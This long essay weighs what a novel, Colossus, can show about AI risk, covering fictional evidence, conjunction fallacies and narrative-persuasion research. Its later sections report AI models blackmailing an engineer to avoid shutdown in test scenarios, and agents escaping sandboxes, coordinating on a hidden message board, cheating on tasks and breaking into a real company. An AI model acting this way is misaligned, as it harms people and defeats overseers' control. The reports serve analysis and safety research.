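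As a rule of thumb, Dennett thinks a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismisses questions such as whether a cow could give birth to a shark. A government could realistically have handed its missiles to a 1960s computer and left out the switch. A computer discovering new physics in an afternoon was a much larger departure from reality when Jones wrote the book. The settings that matter most in the table are therefore also the most realistic, which counts in the novel's favour.

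A conclusion can pass this test and still be false, however. Someone who shares Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster will make the same mistake whether the bodies are stones or cannon balls, and whether they fall from a tower or a cliff.

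## Allowing for how stories are chosen and how readers respond

A reader can change the details of *Colossus* to find out which parts of the plot her conclusion depends on, but this won't show her how Jones chose that plot. He picked it from everything a defence computer might do, and he needed it to hold people's attention for 246 pages. Reading it may also have changed her beliefs in ways she didn't notice. When she decides how much to believe, she has to allow for both Jones's choice and these unnoticed changes.

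### Invented events are not a sample

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about advanced AI, complained in 2007 that more than half the time he brought up the subject, people immediately mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called their mistake *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

People generalise from cases they have seen, so someone who has seen three striped zebras expects the fourth to have stripes too. Yudkowsky thinks people also generalise from fiction. After watching three Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, they expect anyone with a computer wired to their brain to be cold. In his view, they treat *Star Trek* as something that happened somewhere else, rather than as a prophecy. When someone asks whether building a clever AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*,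 he thinks they sound as if they were asking about a real war on Alpha Centauri.

Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. Someone argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised his mistake: "There is no *was* of Tunç Blumenthal." He could only say that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's honest expectations. Yudkowsky treats such a choice as some evidence. Similarly, Colossus never killed anyone, but Jones did think that a story in which it did would seem plausible in 1966. That is direct evidence about Jones and his readers, and only indirect evidence about machines.

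Jones also had reasons for his choices that were unrelated to what he expected real machines to do. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind went extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but less fun to watch. Jones would have had no novel if Colossus had guarded the country quietly for thirty years and then been replaced, or if it had killed everyone in the first chapter. People would write novels about rebellious machines whether or not real machines were likely to rebel.

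Selection continues after publication. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that people remember the writers who guessed right, such as Jules Verne on the travel time to the Moon and Arthur C. Clarke on satellites, and forget wrong guesses such as space pirates navigating with slide rules. The same reader had collected stories about boosting human intelligence and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained.

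Others defended bringing up fiction. Naming *The Matrix* conveys in seconds an idea that takes a long time to explain, though it also brings in some unwanted ideas. A novel can illustrate how something *could* go wrong, so long as nobody treats it as evidence that it did. People who read no science fiction may also be worse off, because they tend to picture the future as the present with new gadgets. These are good reasons to read and discuss novels, but an invented event is still not an observation. The last reason also supports reading several novels that disagree. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which came out as a book in the same year as *Colossus*, also has a computer that unexpectedly becomes self-aware, but this one likes jokes and helps the Moon's colonists win their independence.

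### Ten steps at 0.8

A forecaster can say that she doesn't know what will happen next, but a novelist has to decide. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which a hero carries a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black disc (45%) aboard an alien spacecraft, unless a woman called Susan is there instead of him. Nobody would want to read a whole book like that, so novelists settle every question and present all their guesses to the reader as one story.

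Here are ten of the things that have to happen in *Colossus*:

1. A state builds a computer that can run its nuclear defence.
2. The government gives the computer sole control of the missiles.
3. Nobody keeps a way to switch it off.
4. An enemy state has built a similar machine.
5. The computer asks for a link to that machine.
6. The leaders allow the link and then cut it.
7. The computer fires a missile to get the link back.
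8. The leaders give way.
9. The builders try to sabotage the warheads and fail.
10. The computer destroys a city and goes on ruling.

Suppose a reader assigns each of the story's ten steps a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it. She expects each step to happen, but the probability that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 0.93. Adding the death of Kupri as an eleventh step at 0.8 lowers the total below 0.09, although many readers will find the plot more convincing with it, because it makes the machine's behaviour look consistent.

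This calculation only counts against the claim that exactly this will happen, which hardly anyone believes. The possibility claim needs only that each step could really happen. The conditional claim is about what would follow the hand-over, so the first three steps don't count against it. The forecast claim is that "something like this" will happen, which could come about by many other routes. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.11, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.69. Real routes wouldn't be independent, because a government cautious enough to refuse one would probably refuse others, and nobody knows how many there are. So multiplying the probabilities of one story's steps doesn't show how likely the forecast is, but it does show that the story's coherence is no reason to be confident in the forecast.

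Yudkowsky also objects to letting a story choose the question. If we measure evidence in bits, each bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim. For a scenario as specific as one choice out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, it takes 98 bits to bring the odds up to one to four, and only seven more to bring them to 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find a scenario that deserves attention, and anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. A reader of *Colossus* who asks whether a defence computer will seize the missiles has let Jones choose her question, and she may never ask about a machine that nobody put in charge of anything.

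### The invented AI called Sable

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI much more capable than people, it will kill everyone. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Including it is awkward for Yudkowsky, who warned against fictional evidence in 2007.

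In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nearly every chapter of the book begins with an allegory or is itself a story. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their essay opens by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. In the chapter with the main argument, they found roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words on an invented AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They think a theory can't be tested if it predicts only what future superintelligent machines will do and nothing about earlier ones.

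Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the grown dragons would roast their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

Some commenters on the essay defended the book. One argued that many claims about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, since there are reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. On this view, if a person can already work out how a machine might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a cleverer machine could work it out too.

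The defenders are right that an argument can be good without new data, as Galileo's shows. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a claim about what existing training methods produce. Its truth depends on facts about those methods, so it needs support even if the argument built on it is logical.

Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one way that extinction might happen. They think people can be sure of an outcome without knowing the route to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. If they are right, the story isn't part of their evidence, and neither are the dragons. The critics' objection to the stories therefore doesn't affect the argument's premises, which the critics attack separately. It remains doubtful whether ordinary readers can treat a story like Sable's as only an illustration.

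### What imagining does to a forecast

In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll (not the philosopher Noël Carroll) asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won the upcoming 1976 American presidential election and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, though neither group had learned anything new about the voters. Carroll explained the result by *availability*, the tendency to judge an event likely when it comes easily to mind.

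Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had introduced the idea of availability, showed in 1983 that adding detail to a claim can make it seem more probable. They described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

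Experts made the same mistake at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, where Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and they gave higher figures. The invasion makes the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it, but it also adds another thing that has to happen.

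Jones supplies reasons like this throughout *Colossus*. "The computer fires a missile because the leaders have cut its link" sounds more likely than "the computer fires a missile", but it can't be, because the second covers every case of the first. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65 per cent of people made this mistake in a question about a health survey when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many out of a hundred men fitted each description. A reader can use the same method by picturing a hundred states that hand their missiles to a machine, then asking in how many the machine fires and in how many it fires to restore a link. Counting makes it easier to see that the second number can't be bigger than the first.

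### Facts that stay behind

A reader might think she is safe as long as she remembers that the story is made up. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

In 1997 Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students at Yale and Princeton a story containing weak claims about the real world, set either at their own university or at the other one. Readers' beliefs moved towards the claims only when the story was set at the other university. People seemed to check a story more carefully when they knew its setting. Readers of *Colossus* would then be more critical of its frightened governments, which they know about, than of its thinking machine, which they don't. But when Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the study in 1999, beliefs shifted again and the difference between the two settings did not reappear. Knowing about governments may therefore protect readers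 less than the first study suggested.

In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger reported a study in which volunteers read short stories that mentioned pieces of general knowledge, some of them wrong, and then took a quiz. Volunteers who had read a wrong answer in a story were more likely to give it. Some thought they had known it all along, but De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, point out that this was impossible because the experimenters had made the answer up.

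Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help much. Lisa Fazio, Marsh and others quizzed people two weeks before they read the stories, and reported in 2013 that people later repeated the stories' mistakes even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. Marsh and Fazio had found in 2006 that warning people beforehand that the stories contained errors didn't reduce their reliance on the errors. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error did reduce it, but didn't eliminate it. So a reader gets little from resolving to be sceptical of *Colossus* in general, and would do better to stop at each claim and ask whether it is true.

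False claims in fiction may influence readers more as time passes. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on readers' beliefs straight away and a larger one on people tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after the story, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. This was a small experiment that tested only one delay, and the evidence on lasting effects is mixed. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) cites research from 2001 in which people picked up factual information from fiction but did not retain it well.

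All these experiments used claims that a quiz or questionnaire can test. The conditional claim is looser, and Jones never states it. Still, someone who read *Colossus* years ago could easily feel that powerful computers tend to join forces and have forgotten where she got the idea.

### Absorption and the word "fiction"

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied how absorbed people become in a story, which they called *transportation*. They measured it by asking readers to rate fifteen statements from one to seven, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In their main story, "Murder at the Mall", a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death. They adapted it from a true account in a bestseller by Sherwin Nuland.

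In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs the story suggested and thought better of its sympathetic characters. In the second, with 69, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text. But people who already held the beliefs the story suggested may simply have become more absorbed. So in their fourth experiment, with 258 people, they changed the reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with the story.

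Telling people that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to any of this. Green and Brock explain this with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people automatically believe what they read and need a separate effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader doesn't want to stop and make that effort.

Some evidence even suggests that people are less critical of a story's claims when it is labelled fiction. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) describes a study by Prentice and Bailis in which two groups read the same story. Those who believed it was fiction were more likely to accept claims such as "mental illness is contagious", while those who took it for fact rejected them. This conflicts with Green and Brock's result, and it is unclear which is right. Neither result suggests that remembering *Colossus* is a novel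 protects a reader.

Currie and colleagues doubt that Green and Brock's readers changed their minds. The experimenters questioned people as soon as they had finished reading, when they were probably still upset about Katie. Someone in that state who agrees that the world is dangerous may only be expressing a mood. This is a good objection to that experiment, though a mood wouldn't explain why Appel and Richter found a larger effect after two weeks. Green and Appel (2024) review the later research on transportation and say only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

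Stories also have only a modest effect on beliefs, on average. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled dozens of studies and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it favoured, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But most of the studies used short texts. Someone who spends a week reading *Colossus* might change their beliefs more, or might have more time to think of objections.

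Readers who know a story's subject aren't necessarily less absorbed by it. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who already knew something about the story's themes were more absorbed, and more absorbed readers thought the story more realistic. A computer engineer might therefore be more drawn in by *Colossus* than other readers, or more irritated by it, depending on how realistic she finds the machine.

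### Films about killer robots

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of stories about dangerous machines more directly. According to Good Authority, a politics website, they wanted to find out whether science fiction affects the debate over autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots". They surveyed about a thousand Americans and published the results in 2018. Bleeding Cool, a site about comics and films, reports that they asked people how much of this kind of film and television they had watched, and reminded some of them about frightening fictional machines before asking what they thought of autonomous weapons. The reminder had no significant effect overall, but people who had seen a lot of such films were more opposed to the weapons.

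The survey can't show that the films turned people against the weapons, because people who already worry about machines may enjoy films that fit their views. Young and Carpenter controlled only whether people were reminded of the films. The reminder had no effect, but a few words about films that people saw years ago may be too weak a test. Later surveys have found similar links between watching science fiction and opinions about AI, and the same doubt applies to them.

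Carpenter also found that people's support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether its name mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". She concludes that the idea frightens people, not the label. If so, some of the apparent influence of stories may be a fear that people would have had anyway and that novelists like Jones use.

A story may also affect something other than the belief it seems to be about. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. Reading it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no sign that it made them distrust politics or feel powerless. A reader of *Colossus* might similarly have no new beliefs about computers but be more inclined to approve of people who sabotage warheads.

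### Whether the detail helps or misleads

De Smedt and De Cruz know about these effects and still think that long stories improve people's judgement. Philosophers usually reason about bare cases such as the trolley problem, and in one experiment, even professional philosophers judged these cases differently depending on the order they read them in. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that the bare cases leave out something important. When people think about distant events, they attend to a few central features and overestimate how good or bad the events would be because they ignore the surroundings, which a detailed story describes.

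They give the example of an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which the last humans are fleeing from machines that find them every 33 minutes. The humans' leaders suspect that one of their ships is giving them away, so they destroy it, with 1,345 people on board, and save more than 47,000. Most people who consider the trolley problem quickly agree to sacrifice one person for five. Viewers of the episode see what such a decision is like for the people who make it. The president, for example, keeps the ship's name on a piece of paper on her desk.

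De Smedt and De Cruz also cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction were more comfortable with uncertainty than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty. They say that a novel, unlike a philosophy paper, doesn't have to reach a conclusion, so its readers can go along with a view without accepting or rejecting it.

Borstner and Todorović start from much the same research and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the order of the cases can sway trained philosophers, a novel must be worse, because it adds hundreds of other things that could sway them. Other experimenters have found that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when they can identify the victim, and that the nationality of the people sacrificed affects whether a sacrifice seems right. A novel gives its victims names, homes and families. Elgin compares novels to experiments because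 both isolate a feature, but Borstner and Todorović reply that novelists add the kinds of details that scientists remove to rule out other explanations for a result.

They illustrate this with two works by Ursula Le Guin. In *The Matter of Seggri*, women outnumber men sixteen to one, hold all the power, and keep men out of universities on the grounds that learning would be bad for them. The reader recognises the excuses men once made for excluding women, and rejects them. Borstner and Todorović agree with the lesson, but think that pity for an abused male character makes readers accept it more readily without giving them a reason to. In *A Modest Proposal: Vegempathy*, Le Guin mocks vegetarians by describing the torments of vegetables, which people chop, boil and swallow alive. The writing is just as effective, but the argument fails because farm animals eat plants too. Someone who wanted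 to spare plants should still give up meat.

The experiments on philosophers can't settle this dispute, because both sides can explain the results. Ludwig's *Thought Experiments and Experimental Philosophy* (2016) also gives some reason not to rely too heavily on such research. Ludwig notes that several famous early surveys of people's intuitions failed to replicate, and that a quick answer on a questionnaire isn't the considered judgement philosophers are after. The second point is weaker against the order effects, which persisted when philosophers had time to reflect.

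De Smedt and De Cruz need evidence that readers of long versions get more answers right. Being comfortable with uncertainty is pleasant and may make people fairer, but it isn't the same as accuracy. One of their own examples counts against them. Heinlein's Moon has no laws, and they observe that he avoids two standard objections to such a society by giving the colonists an equal start and letting the friends of murder victims take revenge. Heinlein chose these details because he wanted the society to work in the novel.

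Readers of *Colossus* can try to separate useful details from misleading ones by asking what each detail does. The fact that technicians must service the warheads is useful because it reminds readers that Colossus depends on people, who might exploit this. Forbin's misery as a prisoner makes readers hate the machine, but it isn't evidence about whether real machines would take prisoners. Borstner and Todorović admit that a reader who could always tell useful details from misleading ones would hardly need the story. Changing the details one at a time partly solves this problem, because readers find out which ones matter instead of deciding beforehand.

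### Which facts a reader can take home

The philosopher Stacie Friend, a co-author of *Learning from Fiction*, argues that readers assume a story's world is like the real one except where the work indicates otherwise. She calls this the *Reality Assumption* in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, a 2023 paper for the European Society for Aesthetics. Readers use what they know to fill gaps in the story, and where they think it is realistic, they also take new information from it. A reader of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* doesn't come to believe in ghosts, but she may learn that many people who escaped slavery went to Cincinnati.

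Friend thinks readers are entitled to do this if they have good reason to treat the work as accurate on that subject and no reason to distrust the author. Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* features a conspiracy among climate scientists. Crichton is unreliable about the climate, so a reader who knows this shouldn't learn about the climate from him, though the novel may be reliable about other things. Currie and colleagues say something similar about Hilary Mantel's novels of the Tudor court. Readers can trust them on Anne Boleyn's execution, because historical novelists usually keep to the major events, but not on what sort of person she was.

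The facts that are safest to learn from a novel are often ones the novelist mentions without thinking about them. In an example Friend repeats, Tolstoy's Anna Karenina looks out of a window and sees someone ring the doorbell, so a reader can learn that Russian houses had doorbells. In the same way, a young reader of *Colossus* could learn that nuclear warheads need regular maintenance, or that in the 1960s Americans and Russians feared losing military secrets even to a machine that might prevent a war.

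The machine's motives are different. Readers find the Reality Assumption hard to switch off, and they fill gaps with whatever they know. Friend's example is Ford Prefect in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who comes from a planet near Betelgeuse and wants six beers before the Earth ends. Readers understand him at once because they give him a human mind. This does no harm, since nobody plans to use the book to predict how aliens will behave. With Colossus, readers fill the gap with human motives and may then treat those motives as information about computers.

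Currie and colleagues describe a film that comes closer to being evidence. *Fail Safe* (1964) shows how American bombers might attack the Soviet Union by accident despite the safeguards. If the film had represented the safeguards fairly, they say, viewers would have had reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had believed. Most experts agree that it didn't, because the accident depends on procedures that the air force didn't use. But others could correct a viewer misled by *Fail Safe*, because they could compare the film with a real system. When *Colossus* came out two years later, nobody had built anything like the machine, so not even an expert could say which of its procedures Jones had got wrong.

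## Checking the scenario against evidence from real AI systems

Companies now run AI *agents*, which plan, write programs and operate computers without a person directing each step. Some have acted against their makers' wishes. A reader who wants to know how such machines behave can look at the records of what they did, and *Colossus* can't add much to those records.

### Screening off

A father feels his daughter's forehead and thinks she has a fever. He then takes her temperature, and the thermometer reads 39.5 degrees. Her forehead still feels hot, but this gives him no further reason to believe she is ill, because the thermometer measures directly what his hand could only suggest. Philosophers say that the reading *screens off* the forehead. In symbols:

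P(H | E and N) = P(H | E)

H is the claim that she has a fever, E is the thermometer reading, N is the feel of her forehead, and the bar means "given". For someone who already knows E, the likelihood ratio of N is one. The equation rarely holds exactly, since a hot forehead and a normal reading might make the father suspect that the thermometer is broken.

Suppose researchers have measured how often a certain AI model resists when people try to switch it off. *Colossus* gives no reason to revise their result, because Jones knew nothing about that model. Readers can still reason for themselves about why a machine with a task would resist, but the measurement also tests that reasoning.

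A test makes the novel redundant as evidence only on the point it tests. Researchers can learn how a model reacts to a threat of replacement without learning anything about whether a president would give it missiles. Tests of today's models also don't settle what a much more capable machine would do, but that is no reason to go back to the novel, because Jones had never seen such a machine either.

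### Blackmail in an invented office

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for harmful actions that agents choose on their own. The researchers put models from many developers into invented workplaces. In the best-known case, a model with access to a company's email learned that managers were about to wipe it and that Kyle, who was in charge of the wipe, was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time.

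*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues 2026), a technical post on the same work, quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model's goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do that after being decommissioned, so it decided to prevent the wipe. It called the threat "an ethical gray area" and made it anyway. This is good evidence for the motive premise in the reconstruction of *Colossus*. It is also some evidence for the no-restraint premise, which had no support outside the novel.

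The 96 per cent figure doesn't indicate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situation as a trap, with a strong goal, a threat and a secret the model could use. Small changes to the setup also mattered a good deal. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

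Anthropic reports no blackmail in the same test from any of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5. This bears on whether engineers can build restraint into a machine and know that they have succeeded, which the reconstruction left open. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

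So engineers can build in some restraint, but it is harder to know how much. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. The newer *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution, describing four further kinds of failure by leading models acting as agents in experiments, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

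### A break-in at a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone on sealed-off computers, but some found ways to reach one another and the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

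METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some tasks were impossible. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, they gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got their answers.

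Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. METR's later reading of the transcripts contradicts this, at least for many of the agents, which recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because it seemed useful to the group. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it decided it shouldn't harm a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That agent is more like Milgram's volunteers than like Colossus. Other agents refused to take part.

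METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't question the main model involved, and they didn't examine how its behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI was describing its own failure, so it had an interest in how its account was received. But both accounts agree on the message board, the cheating and the agents that knew they were acting outside their permitted limits.

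### What Jones got right and wrong

| | *Colossus* | Blackmail tests | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To defend the country and keep its link to Guardian | To go on pursuing an assigned goal | To pass a test |
| Means | Missiles that the government gave it | A secret in the company's email | Software flaws, exposed passwords and help from other agents |
| Outcome | It rules the world | Nobody came to harm, since the people were invented | OpenAI stopped the test, after agents had copied some private data |

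Jones's most accurate guess was the link between machines. Forbin never meant Colossus to ask for one, and OpenAI never meant its isolated agents to talk to each other. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the damaged software that the agents had been using as a message board, wiping the messages without realising what they were. Within days the agents had a new board. Colossus also gets its link back, but it does so by firing a missile, whereas the agents looked for another way to communicate.

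Jones also imagined builders who notice a machine's odd behaviour and underestimate it. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the July repair didn't know what it meant.

Much of the rest is wrong as a picture of 2026. Colossus has a single will, while the agents got in each other's way, argued about tactics and ignored requests to pause. Colossus judges people correctly every time, whereas the agents were wrong about the scorer. Colossus protects itself above all, but METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the group. Jones's plot needs a president to hand over control in a ceremony, but these agents took access that their makers believed they had blocked.

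One of the investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was surprising and called it a major warning shot. People who investigate rogue AI presumably know the stories about it, so if the attack surprised one of them, it contained information that the stories did not.

The incident supports the possibility claim better than *Colossus* does, because the agents got past controls that their own builders had set up, though OpenAI regained control and no weapons were involved. The evidence for the conditional claim is mixed. Models sometimes act against people who stand in the way of a goal, which supports the motive premise and shows that restraint can fail. But some agents refused, newer models stopped blackmailing, and OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT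 normally uses. So the typicality premise looks false, because machines' conduct varies with how people train them and set them up. Neither case is evidence about the other half of the forecast claim, whether a government would hand over its weapons.

### When the machine has read the book

The novel may also match the behavior of real AI models because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including stories about rogue computers. Someone whose horoscope warns of a quarrel may go to work in a bad mood and start one, which wouldn't show that the astrologer had any insight. Similarly, a model that threatens people to avoid a shutdown might confirm what Jones thought about machines with goals, or it might be imitating stories like his. We would expect the match on either explanation, so by itself it is not evidence of foresight.

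Anthropic thinks imitation explains much of the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's belief that the behavior came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues say the models "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and included hardly any practice at working as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when a model met an unfamiliar situation, it treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

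To test this, researchers trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misconduct fell even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger experiment combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 per cent. These results show that fiction can change what a model does. They don't show that fiction caused the original problem, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

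Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. For 2,671 of these, they had written thousands of training documents about AIs in similar situations. They wrote none for the other questions, to see whether any effect extended to them.

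| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| The same, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including news, safety research, and stories about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from novels.

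Adding bad examples had surprisingly little effect. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent didn't carry over to the other questions, and a model that answered at random would score 50 per cent. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted. The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do", which is a fair summary of what Anthropic believes but goes beyond what these experiments have shown. The models were also small, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting.

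If imitation is part of the explanation, the behaviour is no less real, and a model's blackmail does its victim the same harm. But a model that resists shutdown because it has read about resisting shutdown is poor evidence about a machine that has read nothing of the kind. The theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on still applies, because it doesn't depend on the stories.

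Copying fiction is a less likely explanation for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating, and to other training in which agents worked together. The agents did sometimes call themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", which recalls the Borg, but engineers use those words too. So copying is the most plausible explanation in the case that most resembles *Colossus*, where a machine threatens people so that it can keep working. The motive in the Hugging Face incident is less dramatic than a novelist would probably choose.

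### Counting the misses

Anyone who searches the news for scenes from *Colossus* will find some. A reader can avoid cherry-picking by listing the novel's events first and then checking every one. The earlier breakdown of the plot had ten steps. Two of them, the request for a link and the cutting of it, have rough counterparts in the Hugging Face incident. Two others went differently there, since the agents restored their link without attacking anyone to force its return, and the builders stopped them. The other six haven't happened, as far as anyone outside government knows. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

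The evidence from real systems is selective as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in METR's own tests. That is sensible for a catalogue, but a reader comparing it with the novel also needs to know how often nothing happened, because Jones and METR both chose their material for its interest. Anthropic, for example, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up later. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's incidents reflect a failure of its own security as well as the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm.

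Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a low rate, probably lower than readers of the headlines would have guessed. It isn't reassuring if companies run millions of agents. A novel about one machine can't show how often such incidents happen.

In a similar exercise in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The scorers judged 171 right and 218 wrong, a success rate of 44 per cent, and set aside another 69 as ambiguous or near misses. Clarke was right on 129 of 277 predictions, Asimov on 23 of 52 and Heinlein on 19 of 60.

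Karnofsky thought this record was fine, given how hard it is to predict events decades ahead. It is hard to say whether he is right, because how good a score of 44 per cent is depends on how bold the predictions were. The scorers also had to decide with hindsight what some vague sentences meant. All three men are famous, perhaps partly because some of their guesses came true, so less successful writers might score worse.

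For a reader of *Colossus*, the most important limit is that the predictions came from essays, interviews and other non-fiction, where writers said what they expected. A novelist doesn't have to expect his plot to happen, so novels would probably score lower than 44 per cent if someone treated their plots as predictions. Judging *Colossus* this way would be particularly unfair, since Jones may have hoped his warning would prevent the events he described.

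### Turning the story into an experiment

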